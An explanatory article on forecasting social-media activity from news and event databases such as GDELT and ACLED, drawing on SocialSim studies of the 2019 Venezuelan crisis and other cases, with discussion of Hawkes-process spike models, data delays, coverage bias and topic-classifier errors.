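# Using news and event databases to forecast social-media activity

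## What is being forecast, and what counts as an outside signal

Forecasting social-media activity means estimating how much people will post about a subject on a particular platform over the coming hours, days or weeks. The simplest forecasts use only the platform's past activity. Others add outside signals, which are records of what happened elsewhere, such as news articles, lists of protests and armed clashes, or posts on a different platform. Researchers have closely studied how much these signals improve forecasts during political crises, when online discussion often follows events on the ground.

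Venezuela in early 2019 is one such crisis. Nicolás Maduro began a second presidential term on 10 January after a disputed election, and on 23 January Juan Guaidó, the president of the National Assembly, declared himself interim president. *Influence Dynamics Among Narratives* (Aravamudan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examined more than seven million tweets about the crisis. Activity jumped between 19 and 21 January, when 27 soldiers attempted a small coup, and peaked on 23 January, during mass protests calling on Maduro to step down. In late February, humanitarian aid arrived and protesters and soldiers confronted each other over it. *Social-Media Activity Forecasting with Exogenous Information Signals* (Ng, Horawalavithana and Iamnitchi, 2021) found very large spikes in tweets about aid on a few days, which coincided with particular events in the country. The tweet counts from December gave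 no sign of any of these dates.

### The terms of a forecast

The **target series** is the counts the forecaster wants to predict, such as tweets per day about aid to Venezuela. Defining it means choosing a platform, a topic, a unit of time and which actions to count. These choices change what a forecast means. In the Venezuela data that Ng et al. (2021) used, original tweets made up only 5.4 per cent of Twitter activity, and the rest was retweets, quotes and replies. A forecast of "activity" there is therefore mostly a forecast of how much people will react to what others wrote.

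Forecasting activity on a topic also requires deciding which messages belong to it. The 20 million messages were too many to label by hand, so annotators labelled 11,218, and the researchers trained a language model on most of those to label the remaining millions. In a test on held-out messages, about a third of the labels the model assigned were wrong, and it missed about a third of the labels it should have assigned. The daily count for a topic therefore contains errors before any forecasting begins.

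**History**, which the technical literature calls endogenous data, is past activity on the target platform, the one where the forecaster wants to predict activity. An **event signal**, or exogenous data, is any input recorded outside that platform. Two common sources are GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports, and ACLED, a hand-coded record of protests and political violence. Activity on another platform also counts, so Reddit posts are an event signal in a forecast of Twitter activity. A **history-only model** uses only the target platform's past activity.

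The **lookback** is how much of the past the model receives, and the **horizon** is how far ahead it forecasts. Ng and his co-authors set a horizon of one week and tried lookbacks of 14, 7 and 3 days. Some of their models predicted all seven days at once, and others predicted one or three days at a time. A one-day model must run seven times to cover the week, and after the first day it takes its own predictions as input, so errors carry over from one day to the next.

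A **spike** is a short period in which activity rises far above its recent level. There is no standard threshold, and whether a rise stands out depends on the unit of time, since a two-hour surge can dominate an hourly chart but barely show in a weekly total. A claim that a model predicts spikes means little unless readers know how large a rise counts and how close in time the prediction must be to the spike.

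### Three kinds of input

A forecaster's information falls into three kinds, according to when it becomes available.

- **Known past:** everything recorded up to the moment of the forecast, including both history and event signals.
- **Known in advance:** elections, trials, product releases, anniversaries and other events with a published date. The date is available, but the outcome and the size of the reaction are not.
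- **Unknown until it happens:** earthquakes, assassinations, sudden arrests.

Maduro's inauguration was on the calendar. The soldiers' coup attempt was not.

A single news story can combine all of these. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) followed posts about DeepSeek R1, a language model that a Chinese company released on 20 January 2025. Public attention peaked a week later, on 27 January, when the company's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's US store and Nvidia lost about $590 billion of market value in one day. Bluesky users close to AI research and computing posted slightly more after the release, while groups further from the subject stayed largely quiet until 27 January. A forecaster working on 21 January would have known about the release, but not about the market fall that later spread the story to everyone else.

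After the wider public noticed, engagement peaked between 1.3 and 1.6 days after the start of 27 January in ten of the eleven groups with enough data to fit reliably. Part of that delay comes from the measure, which counts a user as engaged for 24 hours after each post. Even so, the delay suggests that an event recorded on one day can help forecast activity on the next day.

Some experiments also give the model event data from inside the period it has to predict. In a 2021 experiment by Ng and co-authors, the models received no new Twitter data during the forecast week but could use event data up to the previous day. The result is a **conditional forecast**, an estimate of how much people would post if certain events took place. Making one is easier than forecasting both the events and the posts.

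### Why history alone may fail

Suppose a topic draws 1,000 posts on 19 days out of 20 and 21,000 on the remaining day, with no pattern in when that day falls. A model that minimises squared error does best by predicting the average, 2,000 posts, every day. A model that minimises absolute error does best by predicting 1,000 every day, which is exactly right 19 times out of 20 but, like the first forecast, misses the spike.

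Real history-only models often behave this way. *Modeling information diffusion in social media* (Iamnitchi, Hall and colleagues, 2023) reports that models without event signals often predicted flat lines or series that drifted back towards the average. On the Venezuelan aid topic, the history-only model in the 2021 experiments predicted the quiet days well but missed the large, rapid bursts. History was still essential for predicting the general level of activity.

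The pattern of long calm and sudden bursts is common where news drives discussion. Kalyanam, Quezada and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction and Characterization of High-Activity Events in Social Media*, studied 5,234 news events and 43 million Twitter messages from about one year and found that outside news produced bursts along with long periods of inactivity. A history-only model can learn from such a record that bursts happen and roughly how large they get, but it has much less information about when they will happen.

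### Spikes from outside and spikes from inside

Some spikes in activity start without an outside event, as when a joke or video spreads from person to person. Crane and Sornette (2008), in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function*, asked whether the shape of a spike shows if it came from an outside event or from this kind of sharing. They used daily view counts for nearly five million YouTube videos, collected over eight months.

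Their model writes the rate of views at time t as

λ(t) = V(t) + Σ μᵢ φ(t − tᵢ)

V(t) stands for views from outside the chain of influence, for example because a website featured the video. The sum covers views that earlier viewers caused. Viewer i, who watched at time tᵢ, influences μᵢ further people on average, and φ describes how long those people wait before they watch. Crane and Sornette assumed that φ falls off as 1/t^(1+θ), with θ between 0 and 1, so that most people respond soon and a few respond much later. A process in which each event raises the chance of further events is called a Hawkes process.

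The average of μᵢ determines how quickly a burst fades. If it is well below 1, each viewer brings in fewer than one other on average, and the chain dies out quickly. If it is close to 1, the chain continues through many generations of viewers and views fall more slowly. In both cases the model predicts that views fall after the peak as 1/t^p, but the exponent p differs.

About 90 per cent of the videos had either little activity or random fluctuations. The other 10 per cent, roughly 500,000 videos, had bursts. Crane and Sornette grouped these by the share of all views that fell on the busiest day and measured how views decayed in each group. The last column below, calculated from the decay exponents, shows the number of views on the tenth day after the peak for every 100 on the first.

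| Type of burst | Share of views on the peak day | Growth before the peak | Predicted exponent | Most common measured exponent | Views left on day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside cause, little sharing | 80% or more | Very little | 1 + θ | 1.4 | 4 |
| Outside cause, much sharing | 20–80% | Very little | 1 − θ | 0.6 | 25 |
| Growth inside the platform | 20% or less | Substantial | 1 − 2θ | 0.2 | 63 |

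A single value, θ = 0.4, reproduces all three exponents. Crane and Sornette grouped the videos by their decay alone, so the growth before the peak is a separate check. *Endogenous versus Exogenous Origins of Crises* gives an earlier example that fits the middle row. After a published interview, downloads of a group of research papers jumped from just under one a day to several tens a day, then declined with an exponent of 0.58.

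The table suggests that event signals matter most for forecasting when a burst with an outside cause will begin. Past activity on the platform gives some warning of bursts that grow inside it but almost none of those with an outside cause, so forecasters need the event record to identify their onset. After the peak, past activity becomes useful again if the forecaster can tell which decay applies, since that can mean the difference between 4 and 63 remaining views.

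The classes fit large groups of bursts better than individual ones. Simulations in *Hawkes process as a model of social interactions* (2009) indicate that the universal exponents may hold only to a limited extent for single bursts within a class. A rise in outside arrivals and a rise in internal influence can also produce the same curve of total volume, as Sornette (2026) points out in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*. The delays between individual posts can distinguish the two, because outside arrivals do not depend on earlier posts, while reactions follow earlier posts after typical waiting times. In his simulations, a procedure that compared both explanations wrongly reported runaway internal growth in fewer than 1 per cent of cases where the surge came purely from outside. The procedure can still go wrong if the analyst assumes the wrong waiting time, and it needs the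 time of each post, which daily totals do not preserve.

Many spikes come from both outside news and spreading between users. *Virality detection and control strategies in rumor models* (2025) examines tweets from the week in July 2012 when physicists announced the discovery of the Higgs boson, and finds a pattern around the peak consistent with faster spreading between users, on top of heavy press coverage. Huynh and his co-authors estimated the two parts separately for the DeepSeek news. They measured the direct response among users who followed nobody already posting about it, and the spread along follower links. Among economists, the direct response rose to 342 times its normal rate, but at the peak each engaged user drew in only about one more. Among computer scientists, the direct response rose to 78 times normal, and at the peak each engaged user drew in about 1.5 more. The split is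 approximate because people can also come across posts through feeds and searches, which the follower network does not record.

Activity labelled "inside" can still depend on an outside event. Crane and Sornette illustrated their two shapes with web searches. Searches for "tsunami" jumped suddenly after the Asian disaster of December 2004, whereas searches for a Harry Potter film climbed before its release and fell almost symmetrically afterward. They called the film's curve endogenous because word of mouth built it up. Yet the release was an outside event with a published date, which a forecaster could have entered into a model months ahead. A calendar of scheduled events may therefore be useful even when a curve looks internally generated.

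### The SocialSim programme

Much of the experimental evidence on event signals comes from SocialSim, a former research programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). According to DARPA's *SocialSim* page, the US government relied on small teams of experts to speculate about how information might spread online, and the accuracy of their speculation was unknown. The programme aimed to replace it with large, accurate computer simulations of how information spreads and evolves.

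DARPA tested the research teams twice a year on real data that they had not seen. In *Massive Multi-Agent Data-Driven Simulations of the GitHub Ecosystem*, Blythe, Bollenbacher and colleagues (2019) describe an early test on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Teams received past records and had to simulate activity in February 2018, with about 3 million users taking 30 million actions. The most successful of the paper's six approaches overall drew each user's future actions from that user's past behaviour. It worked partly because GitHub users change their habits slowly.

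Political discussion changes faster. Iamnitchi and her co-authors used three later datasets. One covered the Venezuelan crisis, another covered the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor (a Chinese-backed programme of roads, ports and power projects), and the third covered China's wider infrastructure programme, the Belt and Road Initiative, in East Africa. An "activity" is a single action such as a tweet, retweet, video or comment. Jamii is a discussion forum popular in East and Central Africa.

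| Dataset | Recorded activities | Training period | Test period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | Twitter 16.6 million; YouTube 146,000 | 24 Dec 2018 – 21 Feb 2019 | 22 Feb – 1 Apr 2019 |
| China-Pakistan Economic Corridor | Twitter 5.2 million; Reddit 645,000; YouTube 297,000 | 1 Mar – 28 May 2020 | 29 May – 1 Aug 2020 |
| Belt and Road in East Africa | Twitter 1.8 million; YouTube 20,000; Jamii 18,000 | 1 Feb – 31 Mar 2020 | 1 Apr – 1 May 2020 |

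Other papers from the programme use different portions of the same data. The 2021 experiments, for example, used 20.6 million Twitter activities on Venezuela, ending on 7 March 2019. Error figures from two papers are therefore not necessarily comparable, even if both cover Venezuela.

Ng, Mubang and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Evaluation of Baselines for Forecasting Social Media Timeseries*, trained their models on the weeks around Guaidó's declaration and tested them on the arrival of aid, a demanding test because it was a different kind of event. They also note that DARPA scored the teams' forecasts against the shifted baseline, which repeats the most recent period unchanged.

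All three datasets concern contested politics, and Twitter dominates each. The results may not carry over to sport, entertainment or consumer products, where more of the important dates are public in advance.

### Who uses these forecasts

DARPA's two main intended uses were analysing disinformation campaigns and getting critical information to people during disaster relief. A forecast of when and where discussion will surge can help crisis responders decide when to publish instructions and how many staff should answer questions. Newsrooms could use one to plan coverage around a scheduled trial or election, or to check whether a sudden burst of posts is unusual given that day's events.

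Analysts of influence campaigns forecast how much discussion a topic should attract, then look for activity far above that level, which might come from coordinated accounts. A model that uses only past activity is a poor baseline because it would flag almost every genuine news story as suspicious. A model with event signals can account for posts prompted by news, leaving fewer spikes for an analyst to investigate. An unexplained spike is still only a lead, because the event database may have missed a real event, such as a protest, that caused it.

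## Choosing an event source

An event can help a forecast only if a record of it is available in time. Forecasters mostly use four kinds of source: GDELT, which software compiles from the news; ACLED, which researchers compile by hand; news archives, which store the articles themselves; and event lists that some research teams compile themselves. These sources can record the same event differently. If 300 news outlets cover a march through Caracas, an archive might hold 300 articles and ACLED one protest. The number of entries in GDELT would depend on how well its software recognised that the reports described one march.

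### How software builds GDELT

The researcher Kalev Leetaru created GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone. According to the GDELT Project's *The GDELT Story*, the database draws on hundreds of thousands of broadcast, print and online sources in more than 100 languages. Its records go back to 1979, but the older ones rely heavily on a few news agencies and newspapers, such as Agence France-Presse, the Associated Press and The New York Times.

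The software looks in each report for an actor, an action and usually a second actor on the receiving end, as in "police arrest protesters". It then gives the action a numeric code from CAMEO, a scheme from the University of Kansas that Schrodt and Yilmaz (2007), in *CAMEO Conflict and Mediation Event Observations Codebook*, set out verb by verb. CAMEO has more than 300 types of action, arranged in a hierarchy. A guide from Beijing Normal University gives the example of code 0251, an appeal to ease administrative sanctions. It belongs to group 025, appeals to yield, and to root type 02, appeals. The 20 root types are:

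| Code | Root type | Code | Root type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | Make public statement | 11 | Disapprove |
| 02 | Appeal | 12 | Reject |
| 03 | Express intent to cooperate | 13 | Threaten |
| 04 | Consult | 14 | Protest |
| 05 | Engage in diplomatic cooperation | 15 | Exhibit force posture |
| 06 | Engage in material cooperation | 16 | Reduce relations |
| 07 | Provide aid | 17 | Coerce |
| 08 | Yield | 18 | Assault |
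| 09 | Investigate | 19 | Fight |
| 10 | Demand | 20 | Use unconventional mass violence |

The Caracas march would fall under type 14. Nearly half of the types concern words or diplomacy, and a total count of GDELT events for Venezuela gives a minister's remark the same weight as a shooting. PLOVER, a later coding scheme, drops public statements and appeals and merges types 18 to 20. Ng and colleagues kept all 20 types separate and gave their models a daily series for each.

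Each entry also has a Goldstein score, which rates the type of action from −10 for the most hostile to +10 for the most cooperative. The ONS, Britain's national statistics office, notes that the score ignores scale, so a protest by 10 people gets the same score as a protest by 10,000. A separate field counts how often articles mention the event. That field is usually more useful for forecasting online discussion, because it at least separates a march that 300 outlets covered from one that only a single local paper covered.

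The GDELT Project states that it does not enter an event again once it has seen it. This works only when the software recognizes that two reports describe the same event, which is hard when they differ on the place, the actors or the date. Older academic databases used a cruder rule and kept one entry per day for each combination of two actors and an action. This removes duplicates, but it also combines all protests in Russia on a given day into one entry, whether there was one protest or fifty. GDELT's ready-made filtered data stops in February 2014, although anyone can apply the same rule to newer files.

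CAMEO describes political interaction, so it doesn't cover industrial accidents, natural disasters or epidemics. GDELT covers these in a second dataset, the Global Knowledge Graph, which lists the people, places, organisations and themes in each article, along with counts such as the number of people killed or displaced. This dataset is the better starting point for forecasting activity about an earthquake or a disease outbreak.

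GDELT rescans every article after 24 hours and again after a week. It records edits and deletions in a separate dataset, the Global Difference Graph, so someone who uses only the event table will not see that an outlet withdrew a story.

### How researchers build ACLED

The Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED) relies on trained researchers to record events. According to its codebook, they draw on thousands of sources in more than 75 languages, including news media, reports by international institutions and campaign groups, local partner organisations, and selected accounts on services such as Twitter, Telegram and WhatsApp. They fill in a row for each relevant incident with its date, place, main actors, type, reported deaths and sources, plus a short description. Reviewers check each row in several stages before publication.

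One entry stands for one incident, at a named place, on one day. ACLED sorts incidents into six event types, which contain 25 sub-types.

| Event type | What it covers | Sub-types |
|---|---|---|
| Battles | Fighting between two organised armed groups | 3 |
| Protests | Peaceful public gatherings of three or more people | 3 |
| Riots | Violent or destructive acts by demonstrators or mobs | 2 |
| Explosions/Remote violence | Bombs, shelling, air and drone strikes, landmines | 6 |
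| Violence against civilians | Attacks, abductions and sexual violence by armed groups against unarmed people | 3 |
| Strategic developments | Selected important events that are not themselves political violence or demonstrations, such as ceasefires, mass arrests and looting | 8 |

Several of ACLED's coding rules affect what a daily count means. Researchers combine related actions by the same actors in one place on one day into a single event, and they assign it the type that ranks highest in ACLED's hierarchy. If the Caracas march began peacefully and ended in clashes with security forces, they would record one Riots event and no Protests event. A fall in protests may therefore mean that protests turned violent, so a forecaster should usually add the two types. A clash that continues for five days is recorded as five events. A strike is not recorded unless the strikers also demonstrate,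 although a general strike could easily dominate a country's online discussion.

ACLED's researchers keep revising old entries. An event keeps the same ID number when its details change, and its death count may rise or fall months or years later. When reports conflict, researchers enter the lowest figure until they find a better one. If a report mentions only "dozens" of deaths, they enter 12, and for "hundreds" they enter 100. A forecaster can use these counts to separate large attacks from small ones, but small differences between counts mean little.

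### News archives and hand-made lists

A news archive stores articles without identifying the events they report. Each entry has an article's text, outlet and publication date, and the forecaster searches for words and counts the results. Media Cloud is one such archive. Its *Terms of Use* require an account and describe the platform as best suited to academic, nonprofit and journalistic research rather than commercial market research. GDELT can also serve as an archive, since it offers full-text search and links its events to the source articles.

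Search words alone bring in irrelevant articles. Ng and colleagues therefore used their topic-labelling model to label the news articles and Reddit messages they had collected. They then checked 500 randomly chosen articles and Reddit posts and found about 5 per cent false positives. The check did not measure how many relevant articles the search or the model missed.

Hand-made lists are the oldest kind of event data. Deng and Ning (2021), in *A Survey on Societal Event Forecasting with Deep Learning*, describe projects from the 1960s and 1970s in which analysts gathered press clippings and coded each event's date, actors, issue and source by judgement. Later lists are more specialised:

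- The Gold Standard Report covers civil unrest in Latin America. An independent team at MITRE, a US research organisation, compiled it from newspapers, and it is not open to the public.
- The Social Conflict Analysis Database covers protests, riots and repression, mainly in Africa. The version in the survey ends in 2017.
- The Uppsala Conflict Data Program's event dataset includes only incidents that killed at least one person. The programme also publishes preliminary updates each month.

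Most of these lists are too slow or too old for live forecasting, but researchers can use them to test a machine-coded source. A project team can also write its own short list of elections, court dates and product launches. A list of twenty well-chosen dates may take an afternoon to assemble, and it is one of the few event signals that extends into the forecast period.

### Release schedules and access in 2026

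GDELT updates version 2.0 of its event database every 15 minutes. It publishes version 1.0 as a daily file, released by 6 a.m. US Eastern time and covering the previous day. Version 1.0 also leaves out the reports that GDELT translates from 65 languages, a serious gap for a country like Venezuela, where most outlets publish in Spanish. The GDELT Project says that more than 97 per cent of the events in version 1.0 were reported within 24 hours of happening. The rest are older events that the press first mentioned that day.

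GDELT is free for academic, commercial and government use, and users may republish the data if they cite the project and link to its website. When the GDELT Project announced version 3.0 of its infrastructure, it promised that the 2.0 files would continue indefinitely in the same format. Its undated notice *Coming Soon* announces another rebuild, GDELT 5.0, that will monitor news in more than 400 languages.

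ACLED publishes data weekly, so the wait for new data depends on the day of the week. The last column below is based on ACLED's published release timetable.

| Release | When it appears | Days it covers | Wait for an event in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly: Africa, Middle East, Latin America and the Caribbean | Monday | Saturday to Friday of the previous week | 3 to 9 days |
| Weekly: Asia-Pacific, Europe and Central Asia, US and Canada | Tuesday | Saturday to Friday of the previous week | 4 to 10 days |
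| Expedited: all regions | Thursday | Saturday to Monday of the current week | 3 to 5 days |
| Daily: selected locations only | Within 24 hours | Varies by local time zone | About a day |

ACLED bases access on the organisation behind the user's email address. People who register with a personal address get Open access, which provides only aggregated data. These are weekly totals by province or similar region, which cannot be broken down into a daily series. Research access adds individual events, but with a 12-month lag. Partner access provides weekly event data, and Enterprise access adds the expedited releases.

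Ng and colleagues' models used event data up to the previous day. A live forecast can realistically get such data from GDELT, but can get it from ACLED only where daily releases exist and the user has paid or negotiated for them. A university team with ACLED Research access can repeat such an experiment on events more than a year old, but cannot run the forecast live.

ACLED's *End User License Agreement* (2025) allows non-commercial use and requires companies and government bodies to obtain separate licences. Published work must transform the data enough that readers cannot reconstruct it. Users may not train machine-learning models that substitute for ACLED or that let others extract its data. A model that predicts tweets does neither, although ACLED reserves the right to interpret the terms. Users whose licence ends must delete the data unless ACLED agrees otherwise, so it can be impossible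 to rerun old experiments.

ACLED's *Content Usage Terms* (2025) prohibit benchmarking for any dataset that resembles or competes with ACLED, though they also express support for academic inquiry. Anyone who plans to score a new event database against ACLED should ask for permission first.

### Late, missing, duplicate and false entries

ACLED's data for a given week is still incomplete on the first Monday after it, even for paying users. For *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data*, Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026) downloaded ACLED's African records every Sunday from 30 June 2024 to 1 June 2025 and noted when each event first appeared. On 30 June the database held 445 events for the week that began on 17 June, about half of the 870 it held for that week by December.

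More than half of events appeared in ACLED within two weeks, about 84 per cent within 20 weeks and 90 per cent within 100 weeks, though the last two figures include old events that ACLED added in bulk. Protests entered fastest, perhaps because organisers seek publicity, and deadlier events entered sooner than less deadly ones. After allowing for other differences between countries, the model estimates imply that an unreported event was about 19 per cent more likely to appear in a given week in a democracy than in a closed autocracy, and about 19 per cent less likely in an electoral autocracy than in a closed one. Sudan's events tended to enter early, while in Cameroon the chance of entry peaked around the thirteenth week.

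A model trained on complete old data will make errors on incomplete new data, such as treating 445 events as a sharp fall in conflict when nothing had changed. Forecasters can instead train on vintages, which are saved copies of the database as it stood on past days, so that the model learns from the same kind of partial counts it will receive in live use. Another option is to estimate the final count from the partial one, as epidemiologists did for daily COVID-19 cases. With the figures above, the crude version would multiply the first count by 870/445, or about 1.96, but a single multiplier will often be wrong because delays vary by country and event type.

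Razakason and colleagues group the other errors into three kinds: omission, where a real event is missing; inflation, where the data contain duplicates or events that never happened; and misrepresentation, where an event has the wrong details. Omissions leave spikes in posts without an apparent cause, so the model learns to treat spikes as unrelated to events. Duplicates and false events add jumps in the signal that aren't followed by spikes, so the model learns to give the signal less weight. A wrong date can cause both problems.

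Machine-coded data are usually checked against hand-coded data, which also contain errors. Deng and Ning report that some researchers, after comparing GDELT with ICEWS, a similar machine-coded database, warned against relying heavily on either for local conflicts. In a 2023 study reviewed by Razakason and colleagues, Fritz and co-authors modelled events in the Syrian civil war as a mixture of real and spurious records. They found that ignoring the spurious records could distort the estimates.

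Duplicate events remain a problem even in new systems. GDELT Cloud, a service in beta, codes news reports into ACLED's categories without using ACLED's data. Its *Changelog* (2026) describes a change made on 19 November 2026 that sends more uncertain cases to a second review, so that fewer repeated reports appear as separate events. The service's conflict categories may suit someone who cannot get current ACLED events, but its accuracy needs testing before use.

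An error rate measured for one country may not hold for another, so the safest figure comes from the forecaster's own data. A small audit takes a day or two:

1. Draw 200 entries at random from the country, period and event types in the forecast.
2. Read the source article for each and mark it as correct, false or a repeat of another entry.
3. Take a separate list of events, such as those in a local newspaper, and check how many of them the database contains.

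If 60 of the 200 entries are false, the estimated rate of false entries is 30 per cent, and the true rate is probably between about 24 and 36 per cent. The third step estimates how many events are missing. This estimate will be too low if the second list comes from a newspaper that the database's compilers also used, so the list should come from a different source.

### Press attention in the data

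Every source described here except a calendar depends on someone reporting the event, so its counts vary with press attention as well as with events, a distortion known as coverage bias. Razakason and colleagues describe how Davenport and Ball compared three records of killings in Guatemala between 1977 and 1995, each of which gave a different picture of the conflict. Newspapers concentrated on cities, human rights groups emphasised events with many deaths, and interviews with eyewitnesses highlighted rural violence.

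The quality of event data also varies by location. Weidmann compared media-based records from Afghanistan with US military incident reports. The media's casualty figures were fairly accurate, but locations were less precise for events in remote or dangerous areas. In Africa, researchers found more recorded violence in places with mobile phone coverage, but could not settle the reason from event counts alone. Pierskalla and Hollenbach argued that phones helped armed groups to organise. Weidmann replied that phones may instead make it easier for journalists to hear about attacks. Hollenbach and Pierskalla then showed that the link persisted for the deadliest events, which the press rarely misses, and in simulations where up to a quarter of events in areas without phone coverage went unrecorded.

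Some of the bias that press attention introduces into event data is useful for forecasting posts. Most people who discuss a distant protest learn about it from the news, so the amount of coverage may predict their reaction better than the size of the protest does. Someone forecasting tweets may therefore want to keep the effect of press attention that conflict researchers want to remove.

GDELT adds outlets over time, so its counts can rise even when the number of real-world events does not. The usual remedy is to divide the count for a topic by the total number of articles that day. If articles about Venezuela go from 1,900 to 3,800 while the total also doubles, Venezuela's share stays the same. GDELT publishes daily totals for version 1.0, and users of version 2.0 can add them up themselves.

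Causation can also run backwards, from social media to the event data. Journalists write about what is trending, so an article count may follow a burst of posts. ACLED's researchers also draw on selected Twitter and Telegram accounts. A model may then appear to gain from outside data that partly repeats the platform's own history.

News and event databases reflect the priorities of the press, which may differ from those of the platform's users. A dispute between two celebrities, for example, can draw heavy discussion on a platform for days without appearing in a database of political events.

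### How much data each source supplies

The datasets of Ng and colleagues show how much the sources differ in density (entries per day). The datasets cover Venezuela for 74 days (24 December 2018 to 7 March 2019) and Pakistan for 127 days (30 March to 3 August 2020). For news, Ng and colleagues searched GDELT for events that mentioned the country and collected the articles. The daily averages below are their totals divided by the number of days.

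| Source | Venezuela, total | Per day | Pakistan, total | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles through GDELT | 141,197 | 1,908 | 168,351 | 1,326 |
| ACLED events | 803 | 11 | 2,977 | 23 |
| Reddit posts | 5,598 | 76 | 26,744 | 211 |
| Reddit comments | 59,092 | 799 | 628,159 | 4,946 |

Venezuela had about 176 articles for every ACLED event, and Pakistan about 57. Pakistan had more than twice as many recorded incidents per day as Venezuela but roughly 30 per cent less news. Part of the gap arose because many reports on Venezuela concerned diplomacy, sanctions and aid that ACLED does not aim to record. The gap also suggests that the world's press paid closer attention to Venezuela's crisis.

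Small daily counts are proportionally noisier than large ones. If incidents occurred independently, a series averaging 11 a day would typically vary by about 3 a day, or 30 per cent, through chance alone. A series averaging 1,908 would vary by about 44, or 2 per cent. Dividing the data into categories increases the proportional noise. If Venezuela's incidents were spread evenly over ACLED's six event types, each type would average 1.8 a day and have none on about one day in six. A chance rise from one protest to three would then look like a tripling of unrest.

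However, many outlets reprint the same agency report, so 1,900 articles may describe only a few dozen separate stories. The copies show how widely a story spread, but they do not add independent evidence that the event happened.

Each day supplies one row of data however many articles arrive, so a denser source does not give the model more history to learn from. Ng and colleagues had 53 days of Venezuelan data for training. If only three or four large events happened in that time, the model has only those examples of large events. Collecting news from a longer period, or from similar crises elsewhere, would help more than collecting more articles about the same weeks.

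### Which source for which forecast

GDELT is the practical starting point for daily forecasts about politics or conflict because it is free, is available the same day, and has enough entries for each topic. Article counts as a share of all news, or counts of a few root types that fit the topic, are better inputs than the total number of events. ACLED is worth adding for users with weekly or faster access, since a person has checked each incident and the entries distinguish riots from shelling. Its daily counts work best when combined across event types or summed over several days. Forecasters need to test whether either source reduces the error.

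ACLED is unsuitable for hourly forecasts because it records the day of an event but not the hour. Venezuela's 11 events a day also average fewer than one every two hours. GDELT 2.0 and raw news articles supply a usable hourly series, with about 80 Venezuelan articles an hour in the example above. Their timestamps show when news appeared, which can be hours after the event. GDELT's Frontpage Graph scans the homepages of 50,000 news outlets every hour, so it can also be used to measure a story's prominence from its place on the page.

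Both event databases are much less useful for subjects outside politics and conflict. The launch of DeepSeek R1, for example, was neither an armed clash nor a demonstration, and no CAMEO category fits a product release well. A search of a news archive for the company's name would find it, and a hand-made calendar could include any launch announced in advance. For accidents, disasters and epidemics, the counts in GDELT's Global Knowledge Graph are a better choice than its event table. For jokes, fandom and quarrels between users, activity on another platform may be the only outside record.

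## Matching events to the series in time and topic

A forecaster starts with posts, each with a time and some text, and events or articles, each with a date and a description. A model needs columns of numbers, with one row per day or hour. To convert the records, the forecaster has to decide which ones belong to the topic, how to add them up, and which row each one counts towards. A mistake in any of these decisions can hide a real link between events and posts, or create a false one.

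### Sorting posts and articles by topic

Most projects begin with a list of search terms. Ng, Mubang and colleagues (2022) print the lists behind the SocialSim data. The Venezuelan list includes names (Juan Guaidó, Nicolás Maduro), places (Caracas, Maracaibo) and slogans from both camps (#FreeVenezuela, #HandsOffVenezuela). Broad terms collect much unrelated material. The Pakistani list included "kashmir" and the name of the prime minister, Imran Khan. In Ng and colleagues' 2021 experiments, 52 per cent of the Twitter activity and 99 per cent of the YouTube activity in the Pakistani dataset fell into a leftover category, "other".

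Search terms can also reflect hindsight. The Venezuelan data start on 24 December 2018, but the list of terms includes #23Ene and #23Feb, which refer to dates in January and February 2019, and Venezuela Aid Live, a concert held on 22 February. A forecaster working live could only have added these terms as they appeared, and would have missed some posts in the first hours of each burst.

A trained classifier can then separate the topics within the collection. The one that labelled the SocialSim messages was BERT, a language model from Google. Precision is the share of the classifier's labels that are right, and recall is the share of the correct labels that it finds. F1 combines the two:

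F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On Venezuela, Ng and colleagues measured a precision of 67 per cent, a recall of 66 per cent and an F1 of 66 per cent. On the China-Pakistan corridor, they measured 80, 68 and 73 per cent. Agreement between the annotators who labelled the training messages, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.64 for Venezuela and 0.75 for Pakistan. Disagreement of this size does not set a hard limit on F1. For East Africa, where kappa was 0.65, Ng and colleagues reached an F1 of 83 per cent with a different model, XLM-RoBERTa.

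These errors can distort the count even when the total looks right. Suppose people write 10,000 posts about aid to Venezuela in a day. At the scores above, the classifier finds 6,600 of them and adds about 3,250 posts that belong elsewhere, which gives a count of about 9,850. A third of that count depends on how much people post about other subjects. If the extra posts are all about protests, and talk of protests triples the next day while talk of aid stays level, the aid count rises to about 16,350. The model is then fitted to a spike in aid posts that never happened, and it may learn that protests drive discussion of aid.

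Random errors in the event signal do more harm than steady ones. For the Pakistani data, the same arithmetic gives a count about 15 per cent below the true one, but a series that is 15 per cent too low every day still rises and falls at the right times. If random errors vary as much as the true signal, a simple regression will estimate the effect of events at half its real size.

Because a retweet repeats the original text, misclassifying one tweet can also put 20,000 actions in the wrong topic. The test scores do not reflect this, because the researchers tested the classifier on distinct texts and counted each once. Checking the fifty most-shared tweets by hand takes little time and helps catch such errors.

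Using the same classifier for posts and news, as Ng and colleagues did, keeps the definition of each topic consistent. But a phrase that causes the classifier to mislabel tweets may also cause it to mislabel news articles. When the phrase becomes common, the counts for the wrong topic rise in both sources, and the news seems to predict the posts.

Forecasting only the topics that people can identify reliably can reduce label noise. Ng and colleagues kept the five topics in each dataset with the highest annotator agreement, which left 8.0 million of 14.0 million Twitter activities for Venezuela and 0.4 million of 1.9 million for Pakistan.

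### Adding up by day, type and place

The next step turns individual records into daily counts. For the 2021 experiments, Ng and colleagues built these series from outside sources:

| Source | Daily series | Sorted by topic? |
|---|---|---|
| GDELT events | 20, one for each root type | No |
| News articles | 1 | Yes |
| Reddit | 2, for posts and comments | Yes |
| ACLED events | 6 by event type and 4 by scale | No |

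The GDELT and ACLED counts had no topic labels, so all 18 Venezuelan topics used the same 30 series, and the models had to learn which event types mattered for each topic. With 33 series in all and only 53 days of training data, some series will match the posts by chance. The researchers limited this risk by training a separate model on each source. A forecaster with a short history can also merge event types into broader groups, such as protests, armed violence and diplomacy.

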